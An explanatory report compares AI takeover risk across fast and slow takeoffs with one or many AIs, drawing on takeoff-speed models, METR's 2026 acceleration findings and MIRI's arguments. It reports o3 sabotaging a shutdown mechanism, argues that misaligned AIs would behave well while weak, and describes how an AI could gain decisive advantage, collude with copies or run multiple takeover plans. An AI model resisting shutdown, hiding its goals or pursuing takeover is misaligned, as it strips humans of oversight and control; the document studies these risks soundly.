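# Comparing the Risk from One AI or Many, in a Fast or a Slow Takeoff

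## The scenarios and how they differ

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers who fear that this period could end in catastrophe have long argued about how fast it will go and whether one AI will pull ahead of all the others or many will advance together. In the best-known disaster scenario, a single AI becomes vastly superhuman within days and has no rivals. But a takeoff could also be fast with many competing AIs, or slow with one dominant AI, and it is not obvious how much of the danger comes from speed and how much from the lack of rivals.

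In February 2026, Daniel Filan, host of the AI-risk podcast AXRP, interviewed Guive Assadi for the episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells leading AI labs simulated tasks for training their models, and he spent most of the interview arguing that people would be safer if AIs could own property. Filan asked him about two mixed cases. In the first, one AI becomes far smarter than people, but very slowly, and for some reason there are no other AIs. In the second, 20 different AIs go through a very fast takeoff. Assadi answered that both are worse than the alternative, but that neither is as bad as "one AI that goes very fast". He had no strong view on which of the two is worse.

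Assadi gave this order in a quick answer, without arguing for it. The "alternative" is presumably many AIs that grow slowly. Filan was also asking about a world in which AIs already hold property, so someone who doesn't expect the law to allow that might order the cases differently. Assadi was ranking how dangerous each case would be if it happened, not how likely it is.

Speed and number together give four cases.

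| | One AI | Many AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** (several years or more) | Slow single-AI case: one developer's AI gets a little further ahead every year, rivals give up and rent it, and a decade later nobody can overrule it. | Slow multi-AI case, the baseline: AIs from many developers improve over a decade or more, while courts, firms and governments adjust as they go. |
| **Fast takeoff** (about a year or less) | Fast single-AI case: one lab's AI starts to improve itself in spring, and by autumn it outclasses everybody else put together, in a world that otherwise looks much the same. | Fast multi-AI case: some 20 AIs from competing developers all go from human level to far beyond it within months, and soon run most of industry between them. |

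The slow takeoff with many AIs is a convenient baseline because each of the other three scenarios changes the speed, the number of AIs, or both. Using it as the baseline does not imply that it is safe.

### What "fast" has meant

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by the time between the first human-level machine and a radically superintelligent one. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* lists a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom sorted them this way to show what people could do in response, from using only what they had prepared beforehand in a fast takeoff to rebuilding whole institutions in a slow one.

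In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different measure, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, while the world economy usually grows about 3 percent. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* reports Christiano's own comparison, an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. Growth in this scenario is very rapid but continuous, and Christiano rejects the idea of a leap from a more or less ordinary world straight to overwhelming AI.

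People often treat those two properties as one. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the difference with the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous, each point barely higher than the point a millimetre away, but still too steep to ski down safely. In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs (weighted by economic value) and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. His predicted takeoff lasts about four years if measured from the 20 percent mark, but only one if measured from human level.

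In this report, a takeoff begins when AI reaches roughly human ability. It is fast if it takes about a year or less and slow if it takes several years or more. A six-month takeoff is therefore fast here, although it is moderate on Bostrom's scale and slow in *Takeoff*, where "fast" means days or even hours. The one-year cutoff is approximate. In less than a year, few governments can pass and enforce a new law, and a developer who discovers a serious flaw gets only a few more rounds of training to fix it. A two-year takeoff falls in between and will have some features of both.

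Bostrom's scale also concerns the machine, while Christiano's test concerns the economy, and an AI can become extremely capable inside a laboratory while hardly anybody outside is using it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, separates technical capability from operational deployment and from the transformation of society. It attributes some of the disagreement among forecasters to their forecasting different things. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the review, the median estimate for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as ability, it was 2116. A real delay of 69 years is hard to believe, and some of the gap must come from the questions, since wording alone could move answers by 10 to 15 years. Still, the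 respondents plainly did not expect ability and use to arrive together.

The economic figures can also mislead in the other direction. As *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out, AI might develop slowly but have little effect on output until it is nearly transformative. Suppose AI accounts for 0.05 percent of world output and quadruples every year, while the rest of the economy stands still. After four years, total output has risen by about 13 percent, as it would in four ordinary years. In the fifth year it rises by about a third, and in the sixth it doubles. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, because output doubled in one year without first doubling over four, even though AI grew at the same rate throughout.

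"Takeoff" here refers to AI's ability inside the laboratory, which matters most for the danger of a takeover because an AI that can outwit its developers does not have to wait for widespread adoption. How far AI has spread still matters a good deal, because it affects how much AIs depend on people, what they already run, and whether they have any stake in existing institutions. The fast AI that worries Assadi most is one that overtakes the rest of the world economy combined and so does not need it.

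### What counts as one AI

The number of AIs is harder to determine than the speed of takeoff. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case set in 2030, in which a householder asks an assistant, a future version of Anthropic's Claude, to fix a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and brings in many cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI visits the householder because the improved connection has been running partly through a defence contractor's network. Nobody can work out which AI was responsible, or even how many AIs were involved.

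The Claudes alone are one AI if we count by company or by model, and eighteen if we count running copies. If we count by goals, they could be anything from one to eighteen, depending on whether the copies all share a goal or each has picked up its own. Similarly, a million copies of a model spread over the world's data centres could be one AI or a million.

Arbel and colleagues think that goals should determine whether AIs count as one agent or many, and they argue this with the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two people. But if both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to Betty's crimes and sign over her savings so that no court can seize them. To be effective, the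 law then has to treat the pair as one agent.

The argument concerns legal liability, but it applies quite well to takeover too. If many AIs are safer than one, this must be largely because they can obstruct each other, for example by reporting another AI, outbidding it, or refusing to cooperate with it. Copies that share a goal have no reason to do any of this. So here "one AI" means all the copies and agents that act towards the same goals, however many machines they run on. Two models from the same company count as two AIs if they work against each other, and a lasting alliance of models from five companies may count as one. Assadi named both the single fast AI and "a well-coordinated society of AIs" as sources of danger, but under this definition such a society is also a single AI. Filan's 20 AIs count as many only as long as they don't act together.

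Two AIs with "the same goals" can still be rivals. If you want to climb Kilimanjaro, it doesn't help you that your friend has climbed it. Arbel and colleagues point out that an AI's goals may be like this too, so that each copy wants to be the one that succeeds. For example, two copies that each want the most money for themselves would compete for it. *Takeoff* describes a future in which most advanced systems are variations on a few base models. Those systems could all share a flaw and still compete with one another.

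Nobody yet knows which kind of goals real models have. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, on whether models would let somebody switch them off. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added that this computer held the model's only copy, the models that had already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models care about their copies. The evidence is weak, because the effect was comparatively small and a line about never running again may simply prompt a more dramatic response. Nobody can yet read a model's goals directly from its inner workings, and two copies can behave alike while pursuing different things, so people in a real takeoff might not know which column of the table applied.

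Other writers have terms for how many AIs are dominant in the end. Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote the liability paper, calls an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. The four cases describe the takeoff rather than its outcome, so a takeoff with many AIs can still end in a singleton if one of them beats the rest.

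### Takeover and the other harms

In most of this literature, the catastrophe is takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future without its consent. They might do this by force, or gradually, as people hand over decisions until they can no longer take any of them back. The usual explanation for why an AI would do this is misalignment, meaning that its goals conflict with what its developers or people in general want. Wanting a great deal of something that people also use would be reason enough, even if the AI hated no one.

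A decisive strategic advantage is enough superiority to overpower all rivals combined. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes it as sufficient military advantage "to effectively take over the world", and also raises the question of whether someone could reach the same position without violence, through propaganda and very skilful persuasion. An AI with such an advantage can act alone, but many AIs might take control together without any one of them ever having it.

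Takeover is one of several risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three dangers in a race between states to build superintelligence: a rival gets there first and dominates, the race sets off a war, or people lose control of the AI, which could threaten their survival. People who lose control of the future might live on, perhaps comfortably, in a world that machines run, or they might all die. A case that makes the first outcome likely may leave the second fairly unlikely.

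An AI that has no equal and does exactly what its owners ask would let a government, a company or a handful of people rule everybody else. The danger of rule by a few therefore arises mainly in the single-AI cases, and solving the alignment problem would not remove it.

War takes at least two sides with real power, but the prospect of a single winner can start one before anyone has won. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state which expects a rival to gain a decisive lead may become quicker to attack, and that AI makes such fears hard to settle because nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers that protect a country's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this and thinks countermeasures could defeat such an attack even if a superintelligence planned it.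 He may well be right, but a government that believes the threat is real could still strike first.

The ranking of the cases may therefore depend on which harm is considered. Filan's question about the level of risk concerned something like extinction or human slavery. Assadi expects wars and revolutions to continue in a future with many AIs, and some people to lose their property in them, but regards this as quite different from the outcomes that people worried about AI risk usually describe. Anyone who considers a war between AI-armed great powers a catastrophe in its own right has more reason to fear the fast multi-AI case than Assadi's ranking suggests.

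## Judging whether one system or many will matter

The speed of a takeoff affects how many AIs will matter. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of the next. If AI takes a year to double in ability, the leader's AI is only about 20% more capable than its rival's. If ability doubles every month, it is eight times as capable. A fast takeoff can therefore leave one AI far ahead of the rest even if its developer's lead stays at three months. How likely this is depends on how quickly AI improves once it reaches human level and how long a lead the front-runner has by then.

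### How AI could speed up its own progress

The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is that AI could take over the work of improving AI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson model this process in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They assume that AI can do every task in AI research, so people no longer slow it down, and that the number of chips stays fixed. Chip factories take years to build, so a takeoff of a few months would have to run mostly on existing chips. Software can still improve, which here includes model design, training methods, data, and the tools that let models work as agents. Software has doubled when the same chips produce twice as much useful thinking. A software intelligence explosion occurs if software improvements alone make progress faster and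 faster.

Better software lets the chips run more AI researchers, but the easiest improvements come first and later ones take more work. In a toy version of the model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months for it, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, which is faster than the first. Later doublings take more work in both cases, but progress speeds up only if that work grows more slowly than the number of researchers.

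The returns parameter r puts this into one number. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the work that anyone has done on the problem so far. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Since the workforce has doubled in the meantime, it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. At r = 1 every doubling takes the same time. Above 1 the doublings get shorter, and below 1 they get longer. If the first doubling takes three months, the model gives these times, in months:

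| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Total for a 16-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | about 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 7.3 | about 20 |

If r stayed at 2, software would in theory become infinitely good after a little more than ten months. But r has to fall towards zero as software approaches the best that a given set of chips can do. Nobody knows how far above human level that limit is. Forethought sees no reason to expect it to be just above, since humans are presumably only the first species clever enough to do science, rather than the cleverest possible.

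Whether a takeoff is fast depends on its starting speed as well as on whether r is above 1. Forethought estimated in early 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guessed that full automation might cut this to a month or two. The computers that train a leading model could then run enough copies of it to match millions of excellent researchers, though the first such models might be far less efficient. If they need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of a few thousand people. If the first doubling takes one month, software improves about 30-fold within a year even at r = 0.7. This could easily count as a fast takeoff, even though progress slows throughout.

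### Estimates of r and the doubts about them

Researchers can estimate r from historical data by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, did this for several fields, and Forethought collects the results. The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for the other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for how efficiently AI learns from trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve large logic problems. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a typical efficiency gain of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in programmers and computer science graduates. They get about 4, but advise extra caution with this estimate.

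These figures mostly leave out improvements that let models do new things rather than do old things more efficiently. Eth and Davidson roughly adjust for this and for gains that multiply each other, which gives a range of 1 to 4. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2 because the historical figures come from a time when computing power was growing quickly.

That reduction reflects the most serious doubt about the model. AI researchers need chips to run the experiments that show them what works. If past progress came mostly from growing computing power, software progress could largely stop once the supply of chips stops growing, however many capable AI researchers there are. Each new scale of computing also made new easy discoveries possible, which a fixed stock of chips would not do. But better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can often stand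 in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could also catch design mistakes before a run starts and stop hopeless runs early. All of this is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether r would be above 1. The reduced range includes both a clear fizzle and the explosion in the first row of the table.

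Training a leading model can also take months, and an improvement that requires a new training run has to wait for it, however fast the AI that thought of it can think. Forethought expects this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer can cut the length of a run to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model. Some improvements, such as better tools and instructions, need no long run at all. But when the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", added training runs to its forecasting model in August 2026, the estimated chance of very fast takeoffs fell, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports. If training runs stay near their present length, a takeoff could still happen over several months, but is hard to imagine in a few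 days.

In *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026, Assadi gives a software intelligence explosion a 5 to 10 percent chance. He puts most trust in the low estimate of r for chess, because it rests on a continuous record of changes to the chess program Stockfish, while other estimates rely on stand-ins such as the number of computer science degrees. In other fields with good measurements, such as soybean yields, r is usually below 1, although estimates for semiconductors run from 2.5 to 5. Assadi therefore gives roughly even odds that r has been above 1 in recent AI research. He considers an explosion much less likely than that because the chips would be fixed and AIs would have to produce all their own data, without new text from internet users or new material from data vendors. An AI shut in a room, he notes, could still learn new things about chess but not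 about geography.

The distinction between chess and geography is a good one, but AI research seems closer to chess. An AI can test an idea for training a better model without leaving the data centre, so it could become a much better AI researcher without much outside data. A shortage of outside data would do more to limit the other skills it needs, such as running a factory or judging how a government will react. The reduction from 50 percent to 5 or 10 is a judgement about the effect of fixed chips and data, and no measurement supports its size.

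### The evidence from autumn 2026

Until recently, this argument was about a hypothetical AI and some old data. In the autumn of 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was already speeding up the company's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

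METR's estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many ability tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's account of the findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present acceleration.

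Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also cautions that many of the tasks have clear answers and that progress on messier work may be slower. But Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027*, METR saw no strong diminishing returns either. That finding would be important for r if outsiders could see the evidence.

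Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique like this can produce a temporary burst of progress. METR itself thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI has become the main cause since then.

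For overall progress to double, AI has to speed up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, does the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's ability depends on software and on the computing power used to train it. If AI speeds up only the software, then software has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by a factor of four to nine. Since faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, the factor today may be about ten, as if every researcher did ten days' work in one. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12.

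The agreement is striking, although people are poor judges of their own productivity and Cotra calls her figure very uncertain. If she is roughly right, a shortage of experiments is already slowing software progress considerably, since ten times the labour produces only two or three times the progress. But AI has so far sped it up anyway. Her naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration continues to compound, leads to superintelligence within a year.

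Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra thinks the company has passed it, while Anthropic has said only that it may do so imminently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed their early-warning threshold.

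The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week of the assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's figures as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone, which is about 80 percent of a doubling if the causes multiply (2^0.8 is 1.74). Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of this by November at less than 4 percent. Unless somebody deliberately slows development, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If both arrive in 2027, they will be less than a year apart, which would make the takeoff fast.

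Their separate methods for predicting the superhuman researcher do not agree very well. The runs of their main model that match METR's figures give a median date of February 2027. Extrapolating from what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. A simple model of Davidson's gives superintelligence in about a year if a software explosion happens, which is the point in dispute. Three months earlier, in August, the same group's median dates for something much weaker, AI that can replace human programmers, ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. Since the forecasts moved this far in three months, they could move back.

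In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the AI commentator Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under". He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation rather than one possibility. Past measurements are noisy, and a small error in estimating how fast an exponential accelerates can shift the predicted date a lot. He doesn't doubt that things would move quickly once a superhuman AI researcher existed. He also reports that Christiano, long associated with slow takeoffs, now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

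Assadi's estimate of 5 to 10 percent is older than METR's findings, but they do not refute it. METR measured Anthropic's progress while the company's computing power was still growing and people were still doing part of the work. The explosion that Assadi considers unlikely would happen without either. But his estimate does not cover every kind of fast takeoff. A takeoff could also take less than a year because chips and software improve together, or because progress starts out very fast before it fizzles. Since partial automation already seems to have brought a large acceleration, a fast takeoff now has to be considered likely, though far from certain.

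### How a lead turns into a gap

If a rival is L months behind and ability doubles every d months, the leader's AI is 2^(L/d) times as capable as the rival's.

| Lead | Ability doubles every 12 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 4 times | 64 times |

"Eight times as capable" here means that the leader's software gets eight times as much useful thinking out of the same chips. A rival with eight times as many chips could match the amount of thinking, though not necessarily its quality.

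The formula treats the doubling time as constant, but in Eth and Davidson's model it changes. Suppose the first doubling again takes three months, and a rival follows the same path as the leader three months behind. By the time the leader has improved 16-fold, it is 4.7 times as capable as the rival if the returns parameter r is 2, but only 1.3 times as capable if r is 0.7. The gap keeps widening in an explosion and closes in a fizzle, so r affects how many AIs matter as well as the speed of takeoff. Even in an explosion, the gap eventually closes because the leader reaches the limit of what its chips can do. A rival with similar chips reaches that limit three months later, unless the leader has used the three months to stop it.

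The leading developers currently seem close together, though outsiders cannot measure their leads exactly. The three-month lead used here is an assumption. A lead of that length would matter in a fast takeoff but make little difference in a slow one.

A developer could be further ahead in private than its products suggest, and the data METR saw at Anthropic included unreleased models. The gap could also grow once a takeoff begins. Developers now learn a good deal from their rivals' products, sometimes by training their own models on those products' answers, but they could not learn this way from a leader that kept its best AI for its own research.

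A very rough estimate suggests that a software lead of a given length is already a bigger advantage than it was in early 2025. If software was doubling every six months then, a rival three months behind faced a 1.4-fold gap. If Cotra is also right that software now improves two to three times as fast at Anthropic, it doubles there every two to three months, and a rival three months behind faces a gap of between 2-fold and 2.8-fold.

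With slow growth, one AI can pull far ahead only if its lead lasts for years. At one doubling a year, an eightfold gap requires a three-year lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts that gradual improvement could make one state dominant if nobody else interfered or developed similar AI, but considers this unlikely because others would start their own projects and roughly keep up. In a slow takeoff, one AI could therefore dominate only if something shut rivals out for a long time, such as control of the chip supply or a government monopoly.

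### Whether a gap is enough to overpower everyone

A decisive strategic advantage requires more than a large gap in ability. Bostrom defines it as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination", and in *Superintelligence* he argued that a fast takeoff could produce one. If a takeoff lasts only days or weeks, two projects are unlikely to go through it at the same time, so the first will probably finish before the second begins. A longer takeoff makes overlap more likely. By this reasoning, a project with a three-month lead would finish a two-week takeoff before its rivals began theirs, but in a ten-month takeoff the rivals would begin seven months before it finished.

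Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argued in a 2019 essay, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that a takeoff need not be that abrupt to give the leader a decisive advantage. The faster technology advances, the larger the technological gap that a lead of a given length represents. In Christiano's slow takeoff, technology advances 10 to 100 times as fast as it did in the industrial era, so a lead of four months to three years would be equivalent to a 30-year lead in the nineteenth century. A country with weapons and factories 30 years ahead of everyone else's would have been very hard to resist in 1870.

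In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think that people who hope to win such a race overestimate what winning would gain them. If AI ability is divided into numbered levels, a level 30 system may well defeat a level 15 system, but it doesn't follow that any system can defeat one just a level below it. So if progress is continuous, the leader needs a long lead, not merely first place. They also cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that countries rarely turn such advances into military dominance quickly. Armies need large numbers of drones and other weapons, which take time to manufacture even if an AI can design them quickly.

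The leader may have little time to use its advantage. A rival three months behind will be able to do in three months whatever the leader's AI can do today. To win with a particular invention, the leader has to invent it, build it and use it before others can copy it or find a defence. Nuclear weapons are probably the hardest obstacle to a takeover by force. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive military advantage requires both an extremely rapid leap in ability and a way to prevent nuclear retaliation. Hacking and persuasion need fewer factories than war does, so they would better suit a leader with little time.

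Rivals can also steal the leader's AI. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file, enough chips and some skill can run it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies in 2025 at level two or three on a five-level security scale. Only the top level can withstand a powerful state's most determined efforts. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought China would probably be able to steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the weights too. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

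How much theft helps depends on the speed of the takeoff. If ability doubles every month and a thief needs three months to steal a model and put it to work, the stolen copy will start out one-eighth as capable as the leader's latest model. Theft also may not add to the number of AIs in the sense that matters for takeover. If a misaligned model shares its goals with its copies, then a copy in Beijing and the original in San Francisco are effectively one AI, and both governments are relying on it for protection from each other. Theft would then keep one country from dominating the other, but it would also make it easier for the AI to take over both.

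Diminishing returns could help rivals catch up without stealing anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the argument that advancing the frontier keeps getting harder, while followers can copy what has worked. This seems right if progress depends mainly on more chips and data, and it matches the fizzle in the model, where the gap closes by itself. But if better AI keeps finding better algorithms, the leader might not slow down until it is a long way ahead. So whether one AI or several will matter depends partly on the same unresolved question about r.

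A rival that cannot catch up with the leading AI project might attack it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states that fear permanent domination to consider sabotage and even missile strikes on data centres. Katzke and Futerman note that other states can intervene before a project succeeds if it becomes clear early enough that it will give its owner a decisive advantage. A slow takeoff gives them years to notice and prepare. In a fast one, the project might gain that advantage within months, before foreign governments have agreed on what is happening inside the laboratory.

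One argument against a decisive advantage, from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is that a state needs to control its AI to benefit from it, and an intelligence explosion makes losing control more likely. That is a good reason for a government not to race, but not a reason to worry less about takeover. If the government loses control because its AI has goals of its own, the AI holds the advantage instead.

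Finally, the weaker developers could join forces against the leader, as states have often done when one threatened to dominate the rest. If abilities simply added up, the leader would have to be more than three times as capable as each of three equal rivals to outweigh them together, and more than 19 times as capable as each of the other 19 in Filan's scenario with 20 AIs. Suppose again that all the rivals follow the leader's path three months behind, and that the leader's first doubling takes three months. At r = 2, the leader outweighs three rivals after about six months and 19 after a little over nine. At r = 0.7, it never outweighs more than two. With leads this short, a fast takeoff would probably begin with several AIs that matter. It would narrow to one if r stayed well above 1 for most of a year, or sooner if the leader's private lead were much longer than the lead visible in its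 products.

Abilities do not simply add up across a coalition. Nineteen club players who vote on every move would probably still lose to the world chess champion, and an AI that is much better at planning might beat a coalition with far more computing power. But the coalition would start with more chips, factories and soldiers, which do add up. Its harder problem would be forming in time. Each member has to recognise the danger while the leader is still only somewhat ahead, and trust the others more than it trusts whatever the leader offers for staying out. AIs might be better than governments at making such agreements. But if their alliance wins, and then lasts because its members have come to act towards the same goals, it is in effect a single AI, and the world again has only one that matters.

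## One AI in a fast takeoff

If a fast takeoff leaves only one AI that matters, nearly everything depends on that AI's goals. Assadi and others think this is the worst case. Some of the usual reasons for thinking so apply to any fast takeoff, and others apply to any AI without rivals, so not all of them show that the combination is especially bad. Changing only the speed of the takeoff or only the number of AIs shows which dangers remain.

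### Which dangers come from speed and which from number

When an AI has no rivals, its goals alone decide the outcome. If training has given it goals slightly different from the ones its developers intended, no other AI of similar strength will expose it or fight it, and nobody can punish it afterwards. If there were many AIs, one that broke its promises to people might lose the others' trust. Assadi suggested on AXRP that AIs might even police each other, to protect a system that benefits them all. An AI without peers faces neither constraint. All of this would still be true if the takeoff took ten years.

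A fast takeoff takes away the time people need to notice and correct mistakes. An AI that works 60 times as fast as a person does more than a year's work in the week a company's board needs to discuss a warning. Twenty AIs that matured in the same few months would leave people just as little time, so this danger depends only on the speed of the takeoff.

Two other dangers arise only when a single AI takes off fast. One is an overwhelming lead, since a head start of a few months becomes a large gap only if AI is improving quickly. The other is independence. An AI that relies on people to make its chips and run its power stations has a practical reason to treat them decently. If it takes off slowly, it will rely on them for years, long enough for laws and habits to form around it. If it has rivals, it may still need to trade with them after it has stopped needing people. Only a single AI in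 a fast takeoff could soon need nobody, before any such ties exist. Assadi thinks that property rights would not restrain it, because it could take what everyone else owns. He counts this as a big part of the 5 to 10 percent risk of extinction or human slavery that he would expect even if AIs could own property.

Some invented figures show how the factors can combine. Suppose that an AI is misaligned, and that it takes over only if its developers fail to correct it in time and other AIs fail to stop it. Let the developers fail 30 percent of the time in a slow takeoff and 80 percent of the time in a fast one. Other AIs, if there are any, fail 30 percent of the time. The chance of takeover is then:

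| | Many AIs | One AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 9% | 30% |
| Fast takeoff | 24% | 80% |

Compared with the slow multi-AI baseline, speed alone adds 15 percentage points of risk and the lack of rivals alone adds 21, but the two together add 71. A slow takeoff and rival AIs are both safeguards, and each can prevent some of the harm when the other fails. A fast takeoff with one AI has neither. The effect would be weaker if the safeguards tended to fail together. For example, if similar training gave all the AIs the same flaw, they would be little help against each other, and having many would be almost as dangerous as having one.

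### The argument that nobody would survive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give the bleakest account of this case. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their book argues that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2025) makes the same case. Rob Bensinger and Mitchell Howe wrote most of it, and Soares and Yudkowsky reviewed it. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments step in.

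Their argument starts from the kind of AI that companies want to build. An AI that can finish long and difficult projects has to keep working towards its goal when something gets in the way. The chess program Stockfish does this within a game, where it keeps playing to win even after an opponent spoils its plan. For an AI that acts in the world, people who might switch it off or change its goals are obstacles too. Developers can't yet ensure that its goals are good, because they train its behaviour and can't reliably check the goals behind it. Testing won't settle this, because an AI with bad goals that is too weak to overpower people has every reason to behave well. The first AI that could overpower people is therefore also the first real test, and if it fails, nobody will be left to try again. MIRI calls this having to succeed "on the first critical try".

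A superintelligence with the wrong goals might get rid of people to take the resources they use and to prevent them from building a second superintelligence with different goals. So an AI that started out alone would probably try to stay alone. MIRI doesn't expect trade to protect people either. Under the law of comparative advantage, a party that is better at everything can still gain from trading with a weaker one. But replacing the weaker party can be more useful than keeping it, as it was when people replaced horses with cars.

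As a lower bound on what such an AI could do, MIRI suggests imagining a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people, which gives them about 200 years of thought every week. An AI that capable could prepare several takeover plans at once, and only one would have to work. If it had ten independent plans with a 20 percent chance each, it would succeed about 89 percent of the time. Real plans would be less independent, because several might rely on the same untested technology and a failed attempt could alert people to the rest.

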